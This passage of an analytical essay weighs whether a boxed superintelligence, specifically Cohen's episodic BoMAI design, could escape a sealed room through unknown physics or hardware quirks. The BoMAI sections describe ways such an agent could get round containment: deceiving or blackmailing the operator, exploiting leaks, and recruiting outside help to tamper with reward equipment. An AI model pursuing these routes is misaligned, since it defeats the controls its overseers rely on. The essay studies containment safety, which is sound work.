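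The commenter had also objected that trying to outsmart a superintelligence is a bad idea. Cohen did not think he was doing so. If he could prove something physically impossible, he was comfortable relying on the AI not to find a way to do it. The reply was that nobody can prove anything physically impossible, "only that it is impossible under some model of physics". Normally this makes no difference, but a superintelligence would quite likely understand physics better than people do. The example was the Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical distortion of space that would carry a craft faster than light.

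Cohen agreed that his proof would be relative to a model, which he said was more or less what he had in mind. He proposed assigning a probability to the more specific statement that, under the true laws of physics, an isolated human or computer that has *x* joules of energy in total and can use *y* joules per second cannot transmit information except by the carriers on his list. He thought this "extremely likely" for reasonable values of *x* and *y*, and concluded that a proof that assumed it would still be useful.

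The critic is right about proof, and Cohen did not dispute it. But the point supports only the weak conclusion. The claim that a superintelligence would know more physics concerns the discovery premise, and it doesn't show that there is any undiscovered physics a computer could use. The Alcubierre drive is a poor example here because the usual calculations require astronomical quantities of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce in bulk. If a machine has only as much energy as a chocolate bar contains, that limit is a good reason to dismiss the drive.

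Cohen's reply improves the question by narrowing it. Unknown physics almost certainly exists, but it could well be true that none of it lets this machine send a signal with this much energy, and physicists have evidence that bears on that claim. Of the five premises, he accepts dependence and incompleteness and denies reach. He gave neither evidence nor a number for "extremely likely", though, so a defender of the room still has to establish the claim. An energy limit isn't enough to do so, because it rules out only effects that need a lot of energy, and a faint signal may need almost none, as the gravimeter example shows. The defender also has to show that any unknown carrier would interact too weakly with ordinary matter to be useful.

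### An agent with no use for escape

The room is only one of two safeguards in the design. The other is meant to ensure that BoMAI has no reason to get out. It is a reinforcement learner, which means it learns to choose whatever actions bring it the most reward, and its rewards are the operator's scores. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable learner of the usual kind would have a motive to seize power, because it could then control its own rewards indefinitely. BoMAI's work is instead divided into episodes, each lasting for one session in the room. In an episode with *m* steps, it chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

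*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

and rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

If the operator decides to leave early, every remaining step gets a reward of zero before the door opens. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, all the rewards it is built to maximize are already fixed. Taking over the world would therefore not increase those rewards, even if BoMAI had a plan that would work.

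This works only if BoMAI's model of the world reflects it, and accurate predictions don't ensure that. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. The two have always matched, so past observations can't be used to tell them apart. But if BoMAI believed its reward was the number in memory, it could benefit from tricking the operator into starting a process that later led someone to alter the memory.

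To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use. A model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory to simulate an episode starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. With *β* at one half, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model that tracks how the outside world responds during an episode should need more memory than one that assumes nothing outside changes until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. They prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

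The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model of the environment. The evidence for this is preliminary. Among agents that did well on a public collection of test problems, those for larger environments tended to use more memory. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" takes. In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about BoMAI's behavior before that point. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

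### Whether the second safeguard survives a leak

The second safeguard may not fully make up for a flaw in the first. The critic on the forum argued that an AI with no incentive to leave doesn't need a secure box, and thought BoMAI was such a case as long as manipulating the operator was easier than escaping. The most BoMAI can earn in an episode is *m*, a score of 1 at every step. If it can get that by charming or deceiving the operator, an exotic escape would add nothing. But if manipulation sometimes failed, a reliable route through the wall could still raise its expected reward.

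How much of the second safeguard still holds depends on the direction of the leak. If influence can only go out, nothing BoMAI does outside can affect its reward before the episode ends, so the original reasoning mostly holds. The exception is blackmail. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gave it high scores. Their main reply is that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. That reply fails if a leak lets BoMAI act outside without him. If the operator believed the threat, BoMAI would gain from it during the episode.

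A leak in both directions is worse, because BoMAI could then affect something outside that changed its reward before the episode ended. For example, it could recruit help to interfere with the equipment that records the scores. Escape would be useful again. The theorem would also no longer apply. Its assumption about memory would be false, because the true model of a leaky room is generally not benign and can't need more memory than itself. More accurate learning would then lead BoMAI towards the dangerous model instead of away from it.

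Another commenter asked whether it might be enough for the agent to *believe* that the box works. This could happen by accident if nothing has ever passed through the leak in either direction, because models with and without the leak would make the same predictions about everything so far. The memory penalty would then favor the model without the leak if it was smaller, and BoMAI would have no reason to try the leak. But if the unknown physics also affected something BoMAI could observe inside the room, a model that included it would predict better, and with enough observations that advantage could outweigh the penalty.

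## New laws, unknown effects of known laws, and unmodelled hardware

Cohen and his critic disagreed about whether unknown physics could carry a message out of the sealed room, but "unknown physics" can mean three different things. A new law is a fundamental force, particle or principle that current theory lacks. An unknown effect follows from known laws, but nobody has derived or observed it. Unmodelled device behaviour is something a particular piece of hardware does that its designers' description leaves out. A physicist who examined the hardware might be able to explain it at once.

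Each of these makes a different assumption false. A builder who calculates how much can leave a box assumes that:

- the fundamental laws she uses are correct and complete (*L*);
- her catalogue of what matter does under those laws includes every effect that could get something out of the box (*K*);
- the box she has built matches her description of it (*D*).

A new law falsifies *L*, an unknown effect falsifies *K*, and unmodelled device behaviour falsifies *D*. The builder would not need *K* if she could work out from the laws everything the box, as described, would do, but nobody can do this for a whole computer.

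The errors also differ in how easily she could find them. A new law can add a carrier that nobody knows how to detect. If *L* is true, anything that leaves the box travels by a known carrier, such as light, sound or matter. An unknown effect or a quirk of the hardware could still open a route she missed, or make a listed route carry more than she calculated, but she could in principle detect the leak with existing instruments.

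Cohen's room relies on the assumption that information can cross space in only four ways, which an undiscovered carrier would falsify. It also relies on the operator being unable to start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes, which could prove false because of some overlooked consequence of known nuclear physics. A hairline crack in the glass would contradict neither assumption, but the room would no longer match its design.

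### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

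The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Natural lithium is a mixture of lithium-6 and lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the lithium-6 content of the fuel at 40%, which would make most of the rest lithium-7. The usual explanation, which Nielsen (2026) repeats in *Which Future?*, is that the designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute and thought the lithium-7 would be inert. Nielsen presents the test as a case of outstanding scientists missing a deadly possibility "latent in nature".

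The two forms of lithium react with neutrons (n) as follows:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H, releasing about 4.8 MeV

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n, absorbing about 2.5 MeV

Neutrons can split both lithium-6 and lithium-7 into helium and tritium (³H), a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium, another heavy form. A slow neutron can split lithium-6, but splitting lithium-7 takes a fast one because the reaction absorbs energy. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons of about 14 MeV (million electronvolts), which is more than enough. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. A designer who treated lithium-7 as inert would therefore underestimate the supply of tritium.

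None of this requires a new law, since the reaction only rearranges protons and neutrons under forces that physicists had been studying for two decades. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, conclude that physicists in 1954 should have expected lithium-7 to produce tritium, given what they knew about it. But they lacked a good measurement of how often it did so. One of the first papers on the question appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate covered only part of the reaction and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, a physicist at Los Alamos had come within about 8% of the modern value, mostly by reanalysing existing data.

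However, Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, also found that the familiar explanation is false. Calculations with the laboratory's modern codes show that lithium-7 contributed rather little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, ran the same problem on its codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. They think the real reason may never be fully understood.

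Castle Bravo is therefore weaker evidence than the usual story suggests. A wrong equation of state would be an error about how matter behaves, so it would falsify *K* but not *L*. But the equation might have been only a crude approximation, with no undiscovered phenomenon behind the error. The designers also misjudged the size of an effect they had intended to produce, by a factor of two to two and a half. A containment guarantee with a thousandfold safety margin would hold despite an error of that size, though it might fail if its builders had left out an effect altogether.

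### Superconductivity in ceramics

High-temperature superconductivity is a clearer example of an unknown effect. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance when it is cold enough. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how this happens in ordinary metals. Vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs can flow without losing energy. By the early 1980s the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was about 23 kelvin, or 23 degrees above absolute zero, and many physicists doubted that superconductivity was possible much above 30 kelvin.

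In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at slightly over 30 kelvin in a ceramic made of copper, oxygen and two other elements. Few people had thought of ceramics as promising conductors. Within about a year, other researchers had made a related ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach.

Physicists still disagree about what binds the electrons in these materials, but hardly any of them think it is a new fundamental force. The electrons and nuclei obey quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, as they do in a copper wire, but it is hard to work out what the equations imply for so many particles at once. A full quantum description of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe,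 and a visible crystal has vastly more than 300 particles.

People who know the right laws can still be badly wrong about what matter will do. The expected ceiling on superconducting temperatures was wrong because it was based on a single mechanism. Limits that follow directly from the laws did hold, since the new superconductors conserve energy and cannot send signals faster than light. If a builder claims that nothing in her box could produce a certain emission, her claim is much stronger if a law forbids the emission than if she just doesn't know of anything that would cause it.

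### Circuits evolved on real hardware

The best-known cases of unmodelled device behaviour come from experiments in which an automatic search designed circuits by testing them on real hardware. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described one such experiment, which he had presented at a conference in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other.

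This would have been easy with a clock or a few external components to time the input, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task would be impossible. The search could use only 100 cells, each of which responds within a few billionths of a second, and the tones' cycles were about 100,000 times longer.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete arrangement of the cells. A computer loaded each arrangement onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how much its average output differed between the two pitches. It then produced the next 50 by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Nothing required the circuits to follow the rules of digital design. None of the first 50 could do the task at all, but after about 4,100 generations the best circuit had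 no visible faults. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson held cells at constant values and watched for changes in the output to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that they affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

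Later tests partly explained this by showing that the unconnected cells slightly changed the delays of adjacent signal paths, where timing was critical. How the circuit measured time was harder to explain. It appeared to be inactive while the input voltage was high, but within 200 billionths of a second of the end of a pulse it responded to how long the pulse had been. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The cause may be parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between nearby conductors. That effect is well known, so the chip's unexplained behaviour doesn't suggest new physics.

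*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for circuits that generate a steady alternating signal, called oscillators, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

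Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test for the circuits to score well.

To work as a radio, such a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board could serve as the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. In support of this explanation, the circuit's output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to it and fell again if that person was earthed.

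In earlier experiments, Layzell had found other circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. In a simulation, the circuit also worked with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory's power supply was filtered. Once reloaded, they worked again whether the iron was on or off.

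These experiments are good evidence that a designer's description can omit behavior that matters, and that a search with no knowledge of physics can exploit that behavior. Bird and Layzell argue that the radio could not have evolved in a simulation, because whoever writes a simulation decides beforehand which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. A containment proof has the same limitation. Ordinary computers also produce unintended emissions, and researchers have repeatedly picked up signals from machines with no network connection.

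But neither experiment involved an escape. The radio circuits received signals, and nobody had tried to shield them. The search could rewire the hardware freely, whereas most programs can only choose which instructions a fixed processor runs. It also got a score after every trial, of which there were about 250,000 in Thompson's run. A confined system trying to influence something outside might never learn whether an attempt had worked.

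### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution is a closer comparison with a containment guarantee, because it is a security product that relies on a proof from physics. Two people create a shared secret key by exchanging faint pulses of light, ideally single photons. An eavesdropper who measures the photons will generally disturb them, and the users can detect the disturbance. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, describe the key as "protected from eavesdropping by the laws of physics".

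The proof gives a number, *ε*, which Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution*, interpret as the maximum probability of a security failure, whatever the eavesdropper does. It might be one in ten billion. They list the assumptions behind it, including these:

- quantum theory describes everyone's actions correctly and completely;
- the users' devices do what the protocol specifies;
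- nothing leaves the users' laboratories except what they deliberately send.

A new law could falsify the assumption about quantum theory, and unmodelled device behaviour could falsify the one about devices. The assumption about the laboratories is itself a containment guarantee, and even a proof based on fundamental physics has to take it as given.

Lydersen and colleagues examined two commercial systems and found that their detectors did not match the model in the proofs. Under conditions the model left out, an outsider could control what the detectors registered and could have copied the entire key undetected. This was consistent with quantum mechanics, and the proofs remained valid for detectors that matched the model.

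Nobody could have predicted this from the value of *ε*. Ferradini and colleagues explain that users who know their random-number generator is slightly imperfect can add the probability of a deviation to *ε*. They can't do the same for a flaw nobody has noticed, so the figure of one in ten billion was not the probability that the product would fail.

Lydersen and colleagues told both manufacturers before publishing, and one introduced countermeasures. They saw the discovery of such flaws as a sign that the technology was maturing, and argued that researchers should remove the large ones and include the rest in the proofs. This has taken a long time. Currás-Lorenzo, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Security of quantum key distribution with source and detector imperfections*, presented what they describe as the first proof to handle flaws in light sources and detectors together, for a finite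 number of signals and against the most general attacks. Seven months later, Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections*, still found that most proofs relied on idealised devices. Navarrete, Currás-Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical security analysis for practical quantum key distribution*, wrote that existing proofs didn't capture the complexity of real systems, and offered a numerical method that captures more of it.

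Researchers can at least work on this gap by opening a detector and measuring how it behaves. An AI processor is far more complicated than a photon detector, so describing its physics completely would presumably take much longer.

### How far these cases support the argument

Yudkowsky's air conditioner is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows. People in the tenth century knew neither the relevant laws nor their consequences. But the machine works through electromagnetic forces between ordinary atoms, which physicists now understand very well. Inventors didn't need the modern laws to build one. In 1834, before physicists had agreed that energy is conserved, Jacob Perkins patented a machine that cooled by compressing and evaporating a fluid.

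For an observer who already knows the correct laws for ordinary matter, the air conditioner is an example of an unknown effect of those laws. It supports the possibility of a new law only if our knowledge of ordinary matter today has gaps like those of the tenth century, and a defender of the argument would have to show that separately.

Most of the persuasive cases therefore involve no new law. Radioactivity is the best exception, and X-rays are a less clear one. But we can't infer from the number of cases how likely each type of failure is. Engineers examine devices all the time and can often explain a quirk within months, so the record is bound to contain more hardware surprises than new laws. Writers also choose vivid examples, such as a circuit that turns into a radio.

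With Thompson's chip and the photon detectors, physical theory was right but the description of the hardware was wrong. These cases therefore don't support the incompleteness premise, which holds that current physical theory is wrong or incomplete somewhere. They support a related argument, based on gaps in what builders know about their own equipment. Someone who is certain of the fundamental laws can reject the original argument but still has to answer this one.

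Her confidence in the laws does help, because the laws limit what any unknown effect or badly described circuit can do. Suppose that a computer can draw at most 500 watts. If energy is conserved, it can't keep radiating more than that, however strangely its circuits behave. Thermal noise also sets a minimum energy for receiving each bit, which is

*kT* ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at room temperature, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. To keep any electromagnetic leak below a thousandth of a bit per second, the walls would have to let through less than about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ watts. They would therefore need to weaken the computer's emissions by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁶.

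A good commercial shielded room weakens radio waves by a factor of about ten billion. The builder would need three of them, one inside another, each weakening the waves as much as it would alone. Sound, heat and the power cable would need separate calculations. The design is demanding, but it doesn't depend on knowing how the processor might produce a signal. She could use less shielding if she assumed that only a tiny fraction of the power would come out as radio waves, but she would again be relying on her description of the processor.

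The walls are hardware too, so they can also have unexpected properties. But a metal wall is much simpler than a processor, and the system inside can't rewire it. The builder can test the wall by putting a transmitter more powerful than the computer inside and measuring what gets out. She can't run this test for a carrier that depends on a new law, because she wouldn't know what to transmit.

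## What the history of physics shows about overturned theories

A builder can't test her walls against an undiscovered carrier, so she needs some other way to judge whether one exists. The usual evidence for the incompleteness premise, that current physics has a gap somewhere, is that physicists have often been confident in theories their successors abandoned. Yudkowsky appealed to this history when he doubted that ours would be the first generation to know the true laws of physics.

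### Laudan's list of failed theories

Philosophers call this reasoning the pessimistic induction. Its best-known version is in Laudan (1981). *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* attacks the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is close to the truth. It lists theories that worked well for long periods and that scientists now consider false, including the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, and the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether. Laudan ventured that for every highly successful past theory that we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen that we think do not. If that ratio applied to present theories, each would have about a one-in-seven chance of describing real things.

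Laudan's list is a poor sample, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* notes that the list includes the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily humours, which was never nearly as well supported as modern medicine is. Moti Mizrahi instead drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124, and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them and still accepted 72%. His figures have a weakness too, since scientists may later abandon theories they accept now.

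The ratio would also show less than it seems to, even if it were accurate. Suppose that only one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed as well. The chance that a successful theory is true is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

Success could raise a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%, and most successful theories would still be false. The philosopher Peter Lewis used this kind of reasoning to argue that a long list of overturned theories may show only that true theories are rare.

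Ludwig Fahrbach objected that the failures are old. The amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the theories on such lists come from roughly the first 5% of all science. He thinks it would be hard to find one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and later abandoned. Brad Wray replied that someone could have said the same in 1950, or in 1890, and would have been wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, Wray's reply assumes that science is always equally far from the truth. If newer theories are closer to the truth, they are less likely to be overturned.

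This dispute matters less for containment than for philosophy, because physicists already know that their theories have gaps, so the incompleteness premise does not depend on Laudan's ratio. A builder can still get a complete list of channels from a false theory, just as an engineer can design a bridge using Newton's theory of gravity, which is strictly false. The list fails only if a signal can get out through something that nobody thought to include.

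### Theories that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford calls this kind of failure the problem of unconceived alternatives. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as it supported the theories of the day. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

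Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had raised this worry earlier, when he considered experiments meant to settle whether light is a stream of particles or a wave in a medium. Ruling out one answer would establish the other only if there were no third. "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" he asked, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Quantum theory provided a third answer, in which light has some properties of both particles and waves and needs no medium.

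Duhem's example is an eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. According to Stanford, such an inference is reliable only if we have good reason to think we considered all the plausible candidates first. A containment guarantee has the same form, since it concludes that nothing can get out because sound, light, matter and detectable gravitational waves can't. Stanford's argument applies directly to the assumption that this list of carriers is complete, while Laudan's shows only that some part of the theory behind the list is likely to be false.

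Stanford's version also fits because his unconceived alternatives already agree with the existing evidence. Someone who reasoned well enough could in principle arrive at one without any new observations, and the worry behind the argument is that a superintelligence would do this.

However, this feature also limits how much the alternatives can differ from current theory. Suppose someone had thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in 1750. The evidence would have supported it about as well as it supported Newton's theory, because the two disagree about gravity near the Earth's surface by only about one part in a billion. An alternative that fits all the existing measurements has to make nearly the same predictions wherever those measurements reach, so it can differ greatly from current theory only where no one has measured.

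The philosopher Richard Dawid has proposed a more optimistic inference: if scientists have searched long and hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, there may be few to find. A builder could likewise argue that few undiscovered carriers remain because long searches have found no others. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) identifies unconceived alternatives as the obvious weak point of Dawid's argument. A failed search is good evidence only if it would probably have found an alternative that existed, and a search in the 1890s might well have missed one.

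### X-rays and radioactivity

In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electric discharges through a glass tube with most of the air removed. He had covered the tube closely with black card and darkened the room. According to his biographer Glasser, the room excluded every known kind of ray and the card stopped every known kind of light. Yet a screen coated with a fluorescent chemical lit up. Röntgen reported in *On a New Kind of Rays* that the screen still glowed two metres from the tube, and also behind a book of a thousand pages. He warned against leaving boxes of unexposed photographic plates near the tube.

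The discovery of X-rays comes closer than any other historical case to supporting the argument from unknown physics. A prisoner in 1894 who had a tube like Röntgen's could have sent a message through a cardboard wall by switching it on and off, and a photographic plate on the other side would have recorded it. The components were standard laboratory equipment. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, had even made an X-ray photograph by accident, but he did not realise what it was until he heard about Röntgen's discovery.

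But a wall built for another purpose might have stopped the message. Röntgen found that 1.5 millimetres of lead was practically opaque to X-rays, so a builder who chose lead for its strength or weight would have blocked them without knowing they existed.

Henri Becquerel began his experiments a few months later, thinking that phosphorescent materials might give off similar rays after exposure to sunlight. He wrapped a photographic plate in two sheets of black paper, thick enough that a day of sun did not cloud the plate. He then put a uranium salt on the paper and left it all in the sun. The outline of the salt appeared on the plate, as Becquerel told the French Academy of Sciences in *On the rays emitted by phosphorescence*.

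At the end of February 1896 the weather was cloudy, so Becquerel put some photographic plates, wrapped in black paper, in a drawer with the uranium salt on top. He developed them on 1 March, expecting faint images, and found strong ones. He repeated the experiment entirely in the dark, and five hours was enough to produce an image. The salt's visible glow lasted less than a hundredth of a second after the light stopped, so phosphorescence was an unlikely cause. According to IN2P3's *1896 : The first clue of a new phenomenon*, the black paper stopped the alpha particles from the uranium itself. The radiation that reached the plates was beta and gamma rays from the elements into which uranium first decays.

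Becquerel's wrapping had blocked the strongest light available to him, but it did not block the radiation from uranium, a source he had no reason to include in his test. Chemists had known of uranium since 1789, and glassmakers used it as a colouring. The human body is slightly radioactive too, because several thousand of its potassium atoms decay every second. The weak force, a fundamental force that no physicist had yet described, was therefore producing radiation in every laboratory and in everyone who worked there.

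This is the best historical example of how an unknown law could affect ordinary matter without anyone noticing. It is a weaker example of a way to escape, because nobody can change uranium's decay rate by ordinary means. A prisoner could signal with uranium only by moving or covering it.

### Kelvin's Sun and the splitting of uranium

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated in 1862 how long the Sun could have been shining. He considered two sources of heat. Chemical burning would last only about 3,000 years. The other was gravity, since bodies that fall together to form a star turn their energy of motion into heat. For a ball of uniform density, the energy available is

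*E* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass and *R* its radius. With modern values this comes to about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the supply would last about 19 million years. Kelvin got 20 million, and he allowed for more because the Sun is denser towards its centre.

Thomson ended the essay, which he reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, by calling it "almost certain" that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 500 million years. The true figure is about 4,600 million. The Sun's heat comes from the fusion of hydrogen nuclei, and nobody in 1862 knew that atoms had nuclei. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* adds that Thomson could not have produced a correct theory before the atom's structure was discovered.

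Kelvin did allow for an unknown source, but only in his forecast. He wrote that people could not expect sunlight for many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". His estimate of the Sun's past also assumed that there were no unknown sources, but he stated it without this exception. He therefore knew what could defeat his eliminative inference, yet was still almost certain of a figure that was too low by a factor of nine.

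There was some evidence against Kelvin at the time. *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846–1862* (James, 2009) describes how Charles Darwin calculated in 1859 that a valley in southern England was 300 million years old. Kelvin took the conflict as a reason to doubt the geology. Darwin's figure was far too high, and he soon withdrew it, but the geologists were right that the Earth was very old.

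Nuclear fission was a different kind of surprise. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons from a small source on a laboratory bench and found barium, an element with a little over half of uranium's mass. They were reluctant to believe the result, because every nuclear reaction physicists had seen until then had removed or added only a few particles. The uranium nucleus had split, and each split releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction between two atoms.

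Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. In one experiment they covered the uranium with aluminium foil to keep its alpha particles out of a detector, and the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed the fission. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously.

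Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks by treating the nucleus as an electrically charged drop of liquid. Fission, like superconductivity in ceramics, was an unknown effect of forces that physicists already accepted, so it adds little to the case that the fundamental laws are incomplete. It does show that experts can overlook an enormous effect for four years while their own equipment is producing it.

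### What later theories kept

The main reply to the pessimistic induction is that new theories usually keep what their predecessors got right. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light was a vibration of the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and remain in use. Einstein made sure that his theory of gravity reduced to Newton's where gravity is weak and motion is slow. Newton's theory had attributed a shift of 531 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit to the pull of the other planets. Einstein's theory kept that result and explained a further 43 seconds that Newton's had left unexplained.

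According to *Has Science Established that the Cosmos is Physically Comprehensible?* (2012), we should expect a sequence of false theories if one unified theory underlies everything and physicists approach it gradually. Every theory before the last would be false, but the sequence would still be progress because each theory would be more accurate than its predecessor over a wider range of phenomena. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the history of physics. It argues that later physics could still distinguish the situations that past physics could reliably distinguish, so future physics will probably keep the distinctions that present physics can draw. It also considers an objection from "Kuhn losses", successes of an old theory that its replacement fails to recover.

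The surprises of the 1890s fit this reply. X-rays refuted no tested prediction about black card, which still stops sunlight. Experiments with crystals in 1912 showed that X-rays are electromagnetic waves, like light but thousands of times shorter. Maxwell's equations had already allowed for such short waves, though Röntgen had guessed that X-rays were a new type of vibration in the ether. Nobody had tested whether card would stop waves that short. Radioactivity refuted the belief that atoms never change, but chemists had tested that belief only with chemical reactions, which still can't turn one element into another. Astronomers still use Kelvin's formula to estimate how long a young star can shine before fusion begins.

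In each case, people extrapolated from what they had tested to what they had not, and the extrapolation failed. Future physics will almost certainly preserve the tested figures in a containment guarantee for the channels it lists. But the assumption that the list is complete is an extrapolation, like Kelvin's claim that there were no other sources of heat.

### Whether comparable gaps remain

The same distinction weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with the tenth century. People then had not precisely measured how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, so the air conditioner did not overturn anything they had tested. They could predict the motion of the planets fairly well, using Ptolemy's model, in which everything circles the Earth. The theories that replaced this model put the planets in nearly the same places in the sky. Ordinary matter today is more like the planets than the gas,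 because physicists can already predict its behavior well.

The 1890s are a harder comparison to dismiss, because physicists then had precise theories. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who was famous for measuring the speed of light, said that most of the great underlying principles of physics were probably already established. Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. Michelson's claim must have sounded reasonable at the time, which is a reason for physicists today to be cautious about similar confidence.

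Still, the gaps in 1890s physics were large and involved ordinary materials. Physicists could not explain why a hot gas glows only in certain colours, what was travelling through their discharge tubes, or what kept the Sun hot. Quantum theory, the discovery of the electron and nuclear physics have since answered these questions. The clearest remaining signs of missing laws come from much more distant objects or much fainter effects. Dark matter, which makes up about five-sixths of the matter in the universe, is known only from its gravity. The evidence that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model of particle physics did not allow, came mainly from detectors containing thousands of tonnes of material.

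Dark matter is the nearest present equivalent to the X-rays discovered in 1895. If it consists of particles, they are probably passing through every wall on Earth. But uranium marked Becquerel's photographic plates in five hours, while physicists have searched for dark matter for decades with far more sensitive instruments and have no accepted detection. Finding most of the fundamental particles discovered since the 1960s also took large accelerators, and new physics at high energies generally has very little effect on matter at ordinary energies.

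The history of overturned theories therefore gives good reason to expect that fundamental physics will change, but much less reason to expect the change to matter inside a sealed room. Someone who predicted in 1700 that Newton's theory of gravity would eventually fail would have been right, but would not have known from this to look at Mercury's orbit instead of at falling apples. Similarly, a photographer in 1890 who expected new physics of some kind would not have known to keep her plates away from uranium.

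## Room for new forces and particles at the energies a computer can reach

A new law matters for containment only if it affects the materials in a computer at energies the computer can produce. The reach premise is that some unknown law does this. The main reason to doubt it is that physicists have already tested the known laws in processes far more energetic than any a computer can produce.

### Conditions inside a computer

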